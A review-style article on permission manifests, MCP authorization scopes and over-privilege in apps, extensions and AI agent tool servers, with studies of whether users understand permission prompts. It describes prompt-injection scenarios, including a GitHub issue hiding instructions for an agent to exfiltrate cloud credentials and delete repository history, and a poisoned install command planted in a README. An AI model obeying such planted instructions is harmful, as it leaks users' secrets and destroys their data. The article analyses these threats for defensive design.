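# Whether permission manifests can constrain AI agents with hundreds of tools

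## What a permission manifest is and what it is supposed to do

A permission manifest is a machine-readable list of the permissions a piece of software requests. The developer ships the list with the software, a user or an administrator approves it, and the operating system or another layer blocks anything not on it. Phones, browser extensions and office app stores have used such lists for more than fifteen years. Developers and researchers are now applying them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task by calling outside software.

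*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of an agent that has to write the documentation for a code repository. The agent has a few tools, which are single functions it can call. They come from two servers, one that reads and writes files and one that fetches web pages. The agent reaches both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The file server ships with a manifest that contains a short English description of the server's purpose and two entries, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`. The entries come from a fixed vocabulary of eighteen, which also covers deleting files, running operating-system commands, reading the clipboard and using the camera. The file server declares none of those four.

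Neither entry names a file, so when the agent first runs, it has to turn them into a specific folder and file. The user then sees a dialog that asks for read access to the folder with the code and write access to one README file. The web server's single entry, for outgoing network connections, becomes one address in the same way. If the folders change from run to run, the user has to consent again each time, but the developer of a server that only ever contacts one address can write that address into the manifest.

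The last step is enforcement. Each server starts inside a container, an isolated environment where it has no privileges until someone grants them. The container exposes only the approved folder and file, and a firewall drops traffic to any unapproved address. If the agent tries to add a permission the manifest does not cover, such as reading environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and keys), the run aborts.

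The file server's grant is the set of permissions it ends up holding, which here means reading one folder and writing one file. The manifest would have allowed reading and writing anywhere, but the user's dialog narrowed the grant. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which software should hold only the authority its task needs. In simpler systems, the grant is identical to the manifest. The user approves the whole list once, before the software first runs, and each entry is then an install-time permission. The alternative is a runtime prompt, a request for approval that appears when the software tries to use a permission.

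### Manifests, sandboxes, instructions and policies

A manifest is only documentation unless a separate mechanism enforces it. In the example, that mechanism is the container, which is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Many sandboxes have no manifest and put the same limits on everything they run.

An instruction to the model is weaker than either. A line in the agent's prompt such as "never delete files" is text that the model weighs together with everything else it reads. Tool annotations, which are labels such as `readOnlyHint` that a server can attach to its tools, look more like manifest entries but also enforce nothing. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, concedes on its blog that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a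 sandbox.

An access policy sets out what the owner of the resources will allow, whereas a manifest lists what the software requests. A company might rule that no agent may send customer data outside its network. Such a rule would apply to every program and could depend on the user, the data or the time of day. Usage varies (Bühler and colleagues call the manifest itself an access control policy), but the distinction matters once an administrator uses a policy to approve requests, which MCP now permits.

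### How large the catalogs have become

A tool catalog is all the tools available to an agent in a given deployment. The two-server agent's catalog is so small that its user can take in all the agent's permissions at a glance. Whether users can do the same in other deployments depends partly on how large the catalogs are.

The supply of tools has grown very fast. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and by July 2026 its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). PulseMCP, a public directory, listed about 6,000 servers in September 2025, when Bühler and colleagues drew their sample from it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found 21,587 there in November 2026. Because directories miss many servers, the researchers also ran their own census. They contacted 332,130 remote addresses, of which 101,363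 answered without asking for credentials. Of those, 98,542 offered at least one tool, for a total of 1,179,788 tools, or about 12 per server.

The official MCP registry is smaller. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026. Many registered servers do not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers that run on the user's own machine, drawn at random from a registry census of 24,135, and only 195 started and answered. Those 195 advertised 2,766 tools, or about 14 each. *Ads for Agents* found a similar number of tools per server, though it used a quite different method and covered servers that run remotely.

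*How are AI agents used?* (2026) is the source of a widely cited count of 177,000 tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figure as 177,436, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The November 2026 count of 1.18 million is more than six times as large, but that ratio is not a growth rate, because the earlier study counted tools in public code repositories and the later one counted tools on live servers, where the same tool can appear many times.

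None of these counts gives the number of tools per deployment, because a census counts servers from outside and cannot record which ones each user has connected. At an average of 12 tools per server, seventeen servers would bring a catalog to just over 200 tools. That is a lot of servers for one person's chat application, but not for a company that connects its mail, calendar, files, code, customer records and ticketing to one agent. The number of tools also varies by server, and one for a large office suite can offer far more than one for weather forecasts.

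Some agents keep most tool definitions out of the model's context and load one only when a task seems to need it. A census of servers also cannot show how many tools they load this way, because the loading happens on the user's side. The number matters less for permissions than it may seem, because the agent can call any tool it can load. Loading on demand shortens what the model reads but leaves the grant as large as before.

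Catalogs also change after approval. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registered servers that had more than one. Just over half (51.1%) had changes to their description, packages or network endpoint, and 40.6% had silent changes, in which the meaning or destination changed but every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases, the endpoint had moved to a different host under the same server name. Most of those moves are surely routine migrations, as Kraishan grants, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a server may change on the same day a user approves it. These figures exclude changes to tools, because the registry's records contain no tool definitions.

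### What the MCP rules require and what they leave open

The MCP specification uses scopes rather than a permission manifest of the kind in the documentation example. It borrows them from OAuth, the authorization standard behind the web's "allow this app to see your files" screens. A scope is a named permission that usually covers several API methods, which are operations a service offers to other programs. The current rules date from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers scopes, and its *Tools* (2026) covers tool calls. In both, "must" marks a requirement for anyone who implements the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

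Suppose an agent needs to read a file on a remote server. Its client, the component that handles the connection, sends a request without credentials. The server rejects the request and names the scope it requires, such as `files:read`. The client sends the user to an authorization page, the user approves, and the client receives a token with that scope. If the agent later tries to write, the server rejects that request too and names `files:write`, and the client asks the user to authorize a new token. This second round is called step-up authorization. The new authorization request should cover both scopes so that the agent keeps its read access. The flow adds scopes as the agent works but has no step for removing them when the work is done.

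A server does not have to support authorization. Servers that run on the user's own machine and talk to the agent over standard input and output should not follow these rules, and instead take their credentials from their environment. Bühler and colleagues point out that, in practice, many such servers run as subprocesses of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. The scope system therefore does not cover local servers, which can have the most access.

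Least privilege is also a "should", and the fallback can undermine it. If the server's refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope the server publishes, a list that ought to hold only the minimum for basic use. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake and describes an attacker stealing the resulting all-purpose token. If a server makes this mistake, a client that follows the rules exactly can receive the broadest grant available.

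The specification leaves most decisions about consent to the host application, the program that runs the agent and manages its connections (a chat application or a code editor, for example). The model finds and calls tools on its own. A human should always be able to deny a call, and applications should show which tools the model can see and ask for confirmation, but the protocol does not mandate any particular form of interaction. A separate list of security principles in the November 2025 version is worded more firmly. In that list, Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to get explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

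The strictest consent rule concerns one-click installation of local servers. The client must show the exact, untruncated command it is about to run, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for approval. The client "should" then run the server in a sandbox, but this is not required. The user approves a command line that identifies the package that will start, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from it about which files the package will open.

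An organization can also remove the user from the approval process. The July 2026 release made enterprise-managed authorization an official extension. With this extension, according to the identity vendor Descope, a company's identity provider follows an administrator's policy to decide which agents may reach which servers for which employees, and no consent screen appears. One administrator therefore approves access for everybody. That administrator may read more carefully than a hurried employee but does not know what any given employee will ask the agent to do.

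### Why an agent is not a phone app

A phone app's code largely fixes what the app will call, so a reviewer can compare the code with the manifest and find permissions the code never uses. The same is true of a single MCP server, whose functions someone wrote in advance. But the agent that connects to the server chooses its calls at run time, based on a request in ordinary language and whatever it reads along the way, so its calls can't be checked this way. Surapani and colleagues write that planning steps, retrieved documents, tool outputs and model-generated arguments can all come between the user's request and the action that reaches a service. Knowing whose credential the agent used therefore does not show whether the user wanted that action.

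This makes prompt injection possible, where text placed in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In a scenario from *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a developer gives an agent access to a workspace and asks it to summarize recent issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and update the documentation. One of the issues contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the repository's history. The agent runs with the developer's own access to files, shell and network, so each step runs as an ordinary local action and the log shows a series of legitimate-looking tool calls. A tight manifest would have helped here, because updating documentation doesn't require access to the credentials file or to arbitrary outside addresses.

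Agents change two things for anyone writing a manifest. First, the permissions needed depend on the task, not just the software. An agent that summarizes a mailbox on Monday and clears it out on Tuesday needs different permissions on the two days, even though its code and tool catalog are the same. Second, the risk depends on which capabilities are combined. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. When an agent has all three in one session, a single poisoned web page or calendar entry can be enough to steal data. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations likewise describes risk as a property of the session, so whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent can do. A manifest that ships with one server cannot contain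 that information, because the server's developer doesn't know which other servers the user will connect.

### The claim in four premises

Anyone who claims that a manifest constrains an agent relies on four premises:

1. The declaration matches what is needed.
2. Whoever approves it reads and understands it.
3. The system blocks everything undeclared.
4. The harm in question requires something undeclared.

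A permission manifest can constrain an agent only if it declares the right permissions, the approver reads and judges them correctly, and the system blocks everything else. If the manifest includes too many permissions, an attacker can use the surplus, and if it includes too few, the agent either fails or repeatedly requests more. An approver who doesn't read the list, or misjudges it, adds no protection beyond what the developer chose to declare. Blocking is an engineering problem, and a phone's operating system has a clear advantage here over a local MCP server running with its user's privileges.

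The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. In the documentation example, the user let the agent write to one README file and read one website. Suppose an attacker plants a malicious installation command on that website and the agent copies it into the README, where other developers will find and run it. The declaration was accurate, the user understood it and the container worked, but the attack still succeeds because it uses only permissions the user approved.

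A grant is legible if its approver can tell what it allows, and effective if it prevents harm that would otherwise occur. It can be either without the other. A grant to "read, send and delete all your email" is legible but does nothing against an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. A list of 200 tools with an exact folder or address for each might well stop that attack, but hardly anyone could tell from reading it what the agent may do. Effectiveness is harder to establish than legibility because it requires comparing the same agent with and without the grant. Counting blocked calls is not enough, since a blocked agent may reach the same result by a permitted route.

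## How much more is requested than needed

Software is over-privileged when it requests or holds more authority than it needs. Researchers have been counting over-privileged apps for fifteen years, and the rates they report range from about 20% of apps to about 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in method, but "over-privileged" can also refer to three different gaps.

A mail agent's manifest might request the camera even though the agent's code never uses it. That permission is *unused*. The agent might also read the user's contacts on every run, while its store page promises only to summarize mail. The contacts permission is *unjustified* because the stated purpose doesn't explain it. The agent might also have permission to delete mail, which it needs only on the one day a month when the user asks for a clear-out. That permission is *standing* because the agent holds it on all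 the other days too.

Unused, unjustified and standing permissions all give an attacker who takes over the agent extra capabilities, but the remedies differ. A developer can delete an unused permission and nobody will notice. Deleting an unjustified one changes what the software does, and someone must first judge whether the software's purpose covers it, which sensible reviewers may disagree about. A standing permission can't be removed from an install-time list without breaking some task. Unused permissions are the easiest to find, because the evidence is in the code, and most of the measurements concern them.

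### Comparing the code with the manifest

Researchers find unused permissions with a permission map, which lists the permissions each API method requires. They search an app's code for calls to those methods and use the map to work out which permissions the app needs. Any other permission in the manifest is unused, and an app with even one unused permission counts as over-privileged.

If the map lacks an entry or the search misses a call, N comes out too small and a necessary permission looks unused. Old code that never runs makes N too large, which can hide a surplus permission.

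Google's documentation for early Android was a poor guide to which API methods required permissions. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, found that it listed permission requirements for only 78 methods and didn't match the system's behavior for 6 of them. They therefore modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran many small test programs on it. The tests covered 85% of the API's methods and found 1,259 that check a permission.

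With this map they built Stowaway, a program that analyzes compiled apps, and ran it on 940 apps from the Android Market, then Google's app store. They also checked 40 of the apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions in those 40 apps as unused, and 39 of them were. All three errors came from gaps in the map. Two involved apps that ran a system command instead of calling the API.

Stowaway flagged 35.8% of the other 900 apps. The figure is more reliable for the 795 apps whose calls it could trace completely. It flagged 32.7% of those, or about 30% after adjusting for the error rate in the hand-checked sample.

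Among the over-privileged apps in that group, 56% had a single unused permission and 94% had four or fewer. The most common unused permission only lets an app check the state of the network connection. Felt and colleagues take these low numbers as a sign that developers were trying to request the right permissions. That seems fair, since Android 2.2 had 134 permissions and a careless developer could have requested far more.

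The remaining 105 apps used reflection, which lets a program choose which method to call while it is running, in ways Stowaway could not follow. Stowaway flagged 53% of them. Felt and colleagues suspect both that the tool missed some calls and that developers of complicated code make more mistakes.

### Why later Android rates are so much higher

*Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports on more than 4.5 million app files collected from Google Play and sixteen Chinese app stores. About 65% of the Google Play apps and 82% of the apps from Chinese stores reportedly had unused permissions. In two of the Chinese stores, the rate passed 95%. The most common number of unused permissions was three per app. The study used a permission map that PScout, an earlier project, had extracted from Android's source code.

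Maps of that kind were incomplete. Much of Android's framework is in Java, but some permission checks happen in the lower-level C and C++ libraries that communicate with hardware. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *NATIDROID* that PScout and two successors, AXPLORER and ARCADE, covered only the Java code. Those maps don't link the method that opens the camera to the camera permission, so a photography app that requests and uses the permission counts as over-privileged.

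Li and colleagues also analyzed the lower layer, which added 449 methods to the map for Android 7. They checked 9,475 Google Play apps against the AXPLORER and ARCADE maps, with and without the added methods. Without those methods, each map produced at least one false positive in about 71% of the apps.

These false positives don't invalidate the earlier rates. They came to fewer than one per app, and more than 80% of them concerned a single permission, internet access. The correction lowered the average number of unused permissions per app from 6.88 to 6.03 with ARCADE's map and from 4.36 to 3.52 with AXPLORER's. An app with six unused permissions is still over-privileged if one of them turns out to be used. Both uncorrected maps flagged roughly 96% of apps, and the correction probably changed that share very little. Li and colleagues also checked 100 flagged apps by hand. In five doubtful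 cases, they removed the permissions in question and ran the app again, and nothing broke.

The choice of map affects the count more than the missing entries do. Even after the correction, the same apps average 6.03 unused permissions by one map and 3.52 by the other, a difference about three times the size of the correction. Google had published no complete map to check either one against. Apps that phone makers install before sale, which buyers don't approve one by one, had more unused permissions on both maps, averaging 12.75 and 10.38.

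The gap in the permission map also affects the app store comparison. The camera was among the sensitive permissions that Wang and colleagues most often found unused, but some of those apps probably did take pictures. Their finding that the Chinese stores did worse than Google Play is more reliable than either rate, because they applied the same map to both. Even so, one of the Chinese stores, 360 Market, required developers to obfuscate their apps with its own packaging tool, which could hide calls from the analysis and make more permissions look unused.

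*Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026) reports a far lower rate, with unused permissions in 1,952 of 9,875 Android apps (19.77%) and fewer than two per affected app. The studies differ in their maps and samples, and a change in developers' habits could not plausibly explain the whole drop from 96% to 20%.

The share of apps with at least one unused permission is a poor headline figure. One error about a popular permission can wrongly flag most of the apps in a store, and a harmless unused permission counts as much as a dangerous one. Stowaway's 30% is explicitly adjusted for errors, but it describes apps from 2010. At least a sizable minority of Android apps request a permission they never use, but any more precise estimate depends on the permission map used.

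### Where the surplus comes from

Felt and colleagues also examined why developers requested permissions they did not need, and many of the causes they could identify were honest mistakes.

With so little documentation, developers guessed, requesting permissions whose names sounded relevant. Of the apps with an unused permission to see the state of the Wi-Fi connection, 71% needed the similarly named permission to see the state of the network. Developers also misunderstood delegation. An app doesn't need the camera permission if it sends a request to the phone's own camera app to take the picture, yet 81% of the apps with an unused camera permission sent such a request. Other developers called a method that only reads a setting but requested the permission for changing it, because the methods for reading and changing the setting are in the same part of the API.

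Developers also copied code from message boards, where some of the advice about permissions was wrong. For example, the third Google result for one system message incorrectly stated that apps needed a permission to receive it. Developers also left permissions from testing in released versions. Of the over-privileged apps, 8% requested location permissions that Android had deprecated in 2008, and another 9% requested permissions that Android silently refuses to ordinary apps.

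Some developers may have deliberately requested permissions they expected to need later, because Android at that time would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions. Felt and colleagues raise this possibility but do not estimate how often it happened. The same incentive exists under MCP's step-up authorization, because a developer can spare users repeated approvals by requesting everything the first time. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, describes a related habit in which developers add scopes for new features and never drop them after removing those features.

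Better tools would prevent many of these mistakes. A program that can find unused permissions can also write a manifest from the code, but gaps in the map would then do more harm. A missing entry that causes a false alarm in a survey would leave the generated manifest without a permission the app needs.

### Browser extensions

Chrome extensions have had a permission system since Google introduced the extension platform in 2009. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, describe it as one of three defenses against flaws in extensions, along with isolating extensions from websites and splitting each extension into parts with different privileges. Early studies noted that some extensions had more permissions than they needed, but Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit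 of least privilege?*, call their work the first systematic effort to study the problem in depth.

They downloaded 136,018 browser extensions from Chrome's store in December 2019. To build the permission map, they wrote a script that installed test extensions with different combinations of permissions and recorded which API functions each combination unlocked. Because this tests the browser itself, it should avoid gaps like the one in the Android maps. Only 37.8% of the extensions complied with least privilege. The paper gives the overall rate as 39.8% in the abstract and 48.3% in the introduction. Combining the results for extensions and the older Chrome apps gives a number close to the abstract's.

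The other 62% did not necessarily all request too much. Of the extensions and apps in the study, 8.5% contained calls to restricted functions for which the manifest requested no permission. Since developers requested too little as well as too much, the errors suggest carelessness more than greed. The count also includes optional permissions, which an extension lists in its manifest but receives only if it asks for them later, so users may never have granted some of the surplus.

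An extension's manifest also lists the websites it may access, but comparing that list with the code helps much less in judging what the extension needs, because the same page-reading function could be there for one site or for all of them. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found that 35.2% of the Chrome and Firefox extensions it analyzed requested very broad access, such as access to every page the user opens. Among extensions with permission to use the browser's cookie functions, 54.8% could reach all the cookies in the browser, including those that keep users logged in. These figures don't show how much of the access was unnecessary. A coupon finder for one shop can have the same manifest entry as an ad blocker, and only their stated purposes show that the ad blocker alone needs to run on every site.

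### When the smallest permission is still too large

A comparison of manifest and code takes the platform's list of permissions as given, but that list can itself cause apps to get more access than they need. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) studied 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. They found that more than 55% were over-privileged because the platform's permissions, which it calls capabilities, were too coarse.

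The capability for door locks, for example, covered both locking and unlocking. An app that locks the door automatically at night never needs to unlock it, but its developer could not request one without the other. A second design flaw was that once a user connected an app to a device for one capability, the app received all the others the device supported. An app that asked only to monitor the battery in a door lock could therefore unlock the door.

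These developers had asked for nothing extra. The automatic-locking app would have passed a check of M − N because it uses the one capability in its manifest. But it uses only part of that capability, which a researcher can see only by comparing individual commands. Similarly, Android's internet permission gives a radio app that plays one station access to the whole network, although the app needs only one address.

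When permissions are coarse, a low rate of over-privilege doesn't show that apps have only the access they need. If a platform had a single permission called "everything", no app would count as over-privileged by the manifest test, since every app that did anything would use that permission.

### Permissions that do not fit the stated purpose

Judging whether an app's purpose justifies its permissions requires a standard of what is normal for that purpose. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) uses the app's peers as that standard. It studies third-party apps for Microsoft 365, where permissions are OAuth scopes and some cover a whole tenant, meaning all of one organization's users and data. For example, `User.Read` lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in, while `User.Read.All` extends this to everyone in the organization.

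The researchers crawled more than 8,000 apps but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Microsoft's main marketplace does not publish the full list, so they wrote a program that installed apps in a test organization and recorded the permissions each one received. The program worked for 432 apps. Some installations failed for technical reasons and some apps requested no permissions, so an app's absence from the sample does not mean it was hiding something. Administrators who want to compare apps before installing them can't see the full list in that marketplace either.

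Apps with similar purposes requested very different permissions. Almost 40% of AI translation apps needed just one permission, while others offering much the same service requested 10 to 20. To find the outliers, Longo and colleagues sorted the apps into 24 groups by description and ran three anomaly-detection algorithms within each group. All three flagged 139 apps, or 13%.

Some of the requests are hard to defend. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, requested permission to edit every calendar in the organization and to change mailbox settings. Officely, a desk-booking app, requested permission to delete chat messages across the organization. The project-management app monday.com requested permission to change how every employee logs in. In other cases, the app's purpose justified the kind of access but not its reach. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, has to save its files, but the scope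 it requests for this gives it access to every file in the organization.

The 13% is not a rate of over-privilege, because some apps were flagged for other reasons. One had too few permissions for what it promised. Others used Microsoft's narrow permissions for a single team or chat, which are so rare that careful developers look like outliers. The method also misses any excess that a whole group shares. HubSpot and Applauz, whose descriptions present them as notification tools, requested permission to read Teams conversations, but they ranked among the least anomalous because many other apps in their group requested it too.

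Longo and colleagues inspected eight of the flagged apps by hand. They report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, though their notes on the individual apps describe only four that way. They did not observe the apps in use, so some of these permissions may be unused as well as unjustified.

### Connectors and MCP servers

ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail through connectors, which request a fixed set of OAuth scopes when the user first links an account. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared those scopes with the tools that each connector offered. They worked out which scopes would permit each tool and used a solver to find the least powerful set that covered all of them. Of the nine connectors for which they give results, these six requested more than that:

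| Connector | API methods allowed by the requested scopes | API methods allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only read access, but their scopes also allowed them to change and delete emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector had a similar mismatch, although the scope that caused it was optional.

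These permissions are unused, since no tool on the connector needs them. An injected instruction can't delete mail through a connector that has no tool for deleting mail. But anyone who steals the connector's token can delete mail with it, and the vendor could later add a deletion tool without asking the user for a broader scope.

Even the smallest sufficient scopes allow more than the tools need. In the test tasks that Zhu and colleagues generated, these scopes allowed about 30 methods on average, although the simplest tasks called only one. An agent developer who requests the minimum is in the same position as the developer of the automatic door lock.

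MCP servers seldom ship with a manifest that researchers could compare with the code. For servers that connect to databases, researchers can use the setup instructions instead, because these tell the user which database privileges to grant. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public database servers, selected from 10,862 records of MCP servers. They sorted both the documented privileges and the operations in the code into three levels: reading data, changing data and administering the database.

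The documentation for 207 of the servers (81.5%) asked for a higher privilege level than the code required. Forty-seven servers explicitly requested root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those contained only commands to read and insert data. One recommended a superuser account for code that only reads three tables of metadata.

This is the most direct measurement of unused permissions in MCP servers, but its three levels are too coarse to catch smaller excesses, such as access to a table the server never reads. It may also overcount, because some database servers offer a general query tool that passes on whatever command the model writes. Ma and colleagues compared only what was visible in the code, which leaves out commands that arrive at run time, and it is hard to say what permissions such a server needs. The rate may not apply to other kinds of server, because pasting in an administrator's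 login is an easy way to get a database connection working, and a weather server has no equivalent.

Studies of MCP servers in general have examined what the servers can access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit that detects risky capabilities by scanning a server's code and running the server in a sandbox. Neither approach by itself shows that a server has more access than it needs. A server that fetches web pages is supposed to use the network, but whether it also needs to run system commands depends on what its developer says it is for.

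### Permissions that only some tasks need

All these measurements are per app, connector or server, so none captures standing permissions, which an agent keeps between requests. These are probably most of the surplus for an agent with a large tool catalog. The ten services in the *MiniScope* tests, which include Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, have 933 API methods in total. An agent could hold scopes for all ten, with every scope justified and used at some point, and still need only two or three methods for the current request.

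*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts more than 90 tools on GitHub's official MCP server, including high-risk ones, and observes that most host applications give users no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset. A user who wants summaries of open issues therefore also gives the agent tools for destructive operations, which an attacker can try to use through prompt injection. *MCP-38* points out that when several servers are connected, the attacker gains the combined capabilities of all of them.

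To measure how far an agent's standing permissions exceed its needs, a researcher would have to record what the agent does on each task and compare that with the permissions it held at the time. These records could overstate the need, because agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. A month of records could also miss a permission that the user needs only once a year.

The surplus can also grow without any new request. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all host applications enable new tools as soon as a server adds them. If an update to a remote server adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can call it immediately, and the user may not know it exists.

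## Whether people read and understand permission requests

A surplus permission does less damage if the person approving the list notices it and refuses. To do that, they have to look at the list, understand what it allows and let that affect their decision. Researchers measure these steps separately, as attention, comprehension and influence, because someone may read the whole list and misunderstand it, or understand it and install the app anyway.

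### Android's install screen

Before version 6.0, Android showed an app's permissions once, on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues ran both a survey and a laboratory study of that screen so that they could check the results of one against the other.

The survey's 308 usable responses came from people recruited in September 2011 through advertisements inside Android apps, which offered a free MP3 as a reward. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% ticked permissions and 71.1% ticked some kind of review.

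People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so a month later the researchers watched 25 Android users install apps on their own phones. The recruiting advertisement didn't mention security. Each participant had to find and install a coupon app, and all the top-ranked ones requested several permissions. After each participant passed the permissions screen, the researchers asked what had been on it. They excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the screen listed them, and ten did not know the list existed. Two of the people who had never read the screen thought it contained legal terms.

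Four of the 24 people looked, or 17%, which almost exactly matches the survey. The match is partly luck, because with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%, but even 37% would mean that most people don't look.

The survey showed each respondent three permission warnings, drawn at random from a set of eleven questions, and asked what each would let an app do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right (2.6%). On average, people got 21% of the questions right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and another 32% of answers were partly right. Scores varied a lot by permission. For reading the calendar, 45.5% of answers were fully correct, compared with 4.7% for "read phone state and identity", which lets an app learn the phone's number and track its owner across apps. The researchers had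 to revise their own answer to the camera question after discovering that any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission.

Felt and colleagues expected people to do better with an app they knew. In the laboratory, participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used. On average they described 39% correctly, and the best score was 83%. Nearly all the overly broad answers came from the category headings above the permissions.

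The researchers then asked whether the same app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge. Nine of the 25 participants answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app lacked the permission, 11 thought it could send texts anyway. One of them had done some Android programming, but he didn't know whether texting had its own permission and assumed that two other permissions covered it. To tell what an app couldn't do, a person had to know which of Android's 134 permissions were missing from its list.

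The share of people who reported refusing an app because of its permissions depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In the survey, 56.7% claimed to have done so at least once. In the laboratory, when interviewers asked for details, only 5 of 25 participants could describe a case. Two of those five had scored very badly on comprehension, and one of the two could not describe a single permission correctly. A refusal based on a misunderstanding is as likely to block a harmless app as a harmful one. Only two of the 25 participants had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and at some point cancelled an installation because of them.

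### What people say they read

Later experiments found an even wider gap between what people say and what they do. In *Influence of Privacy Attitude and Privacy Cue Framing on Android App Choices*, Rajivan and Camp (2016) built a web simulation of Google's app store and had 480 people choose four out of eight apps in each of eight categories. The permissions page showed collapsed entries, and the software recorded whether anyone clicked to open one. Afterwards, almost 97% of participants said they read permissions at least sometimes when installing apps.

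Few participants opened any permissions, although the exact share is unclear. A manuscript of the study, *Too Much Too Late*, reports that about 78% opened none during the entire experiment, but gives the figure as 71% in its discussion. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues, 2020) cites the published paper for a third figure, that only 13% viewed the permissions by clicking on them. The share who opened at least one is therefore between 13% and 29%. Clicks are also a rough measure of attention, because participants could read the collapsed entries without opening them. Participants also knew that no app would really be installed, which gave them less reason to care.

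Momenzadeh and colleagues made the task more realistic by giving tablets with a working app store to 60 people they had met at a public library and a farmers market. The participants checked the permissions before 7% of their installations. When asked about their habits, 22% said they checked always or almost every time, and 79.6% said they had refused an app over its permissions in the past, which happened once during the experiment.

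### When nearly every app carries a warning

In the 2012 laboratory study, ten people knew about the permission list but skipped it, and three of them volunteered that they used to read it. Another participant had once worried about the location permission but gradually stopped because so many apps requested it. This was a sensible reaction to such frequent requests. Felt and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions*, for the estimate that users see permission warnings for about 90% of apps.

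A warning that appears on most harmless apps does little to help users identify malicious ones. Suppose that 10 apps in a store of 1,000 are malicious and that all 10 carry a warning. If 90% of the 990 harmless apps also carry one, 901 apps have warnings, and 1.1% of those are malicious. A user who picked an app at random from the whole store would face a 1% risk. If only 10% of the harmless apps carried a warning, 9.2% of the apps with warnings would be malicious. Only the number of harmless apps with warnings differs between the two cases, so designers have to consider how often harmless software triggers a warning.

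Users can still learn something from which permissions an app requests. A flashlight app that requests permission to send text messages is suspicious even if every app in the store requests something. But users must understand the request as well as notice it, and the suspicious permission must be unusual. Among browser extensions, the most powerful permission is also the most common. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all data on all websites (*Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, 2021).

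### Browser extensions and Google accounts

Kariryaa and colleagues also surveyed 353 people about what extensions can do. They built a dummy extension with the combined permissions of five popular ones and captured the dialog each browser showed for it. Chrome's had three entries and Firefox's had eight, and only Safari's mentioned passwords and credit cards. The survey described ten scenarios without calling any harmful. In one, an extension reads usernames and passwords and stores them on an outside server. Chrome's permission to "read and change all your data on the websites you visit" allows this, but a user has to infer this from the wording.

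Respondents mostly knew about their extensions' useful features and knew little about what else the same permissions allowed. Their estimates of how likely a scenario was seemed to depend on how intrusive it would be. They preferred permission statements that made clear what would happen. They said they were interested in learning more, but they trusted the developers and did little to protect their data.

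Consent screens for online accounts are closer to what an agent's user sees, because many agent connectors use the same OAuth scopes. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared what people remembered granting with what they had granted. They surveyed 432 Google users. For a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of outside apps with access to their account.

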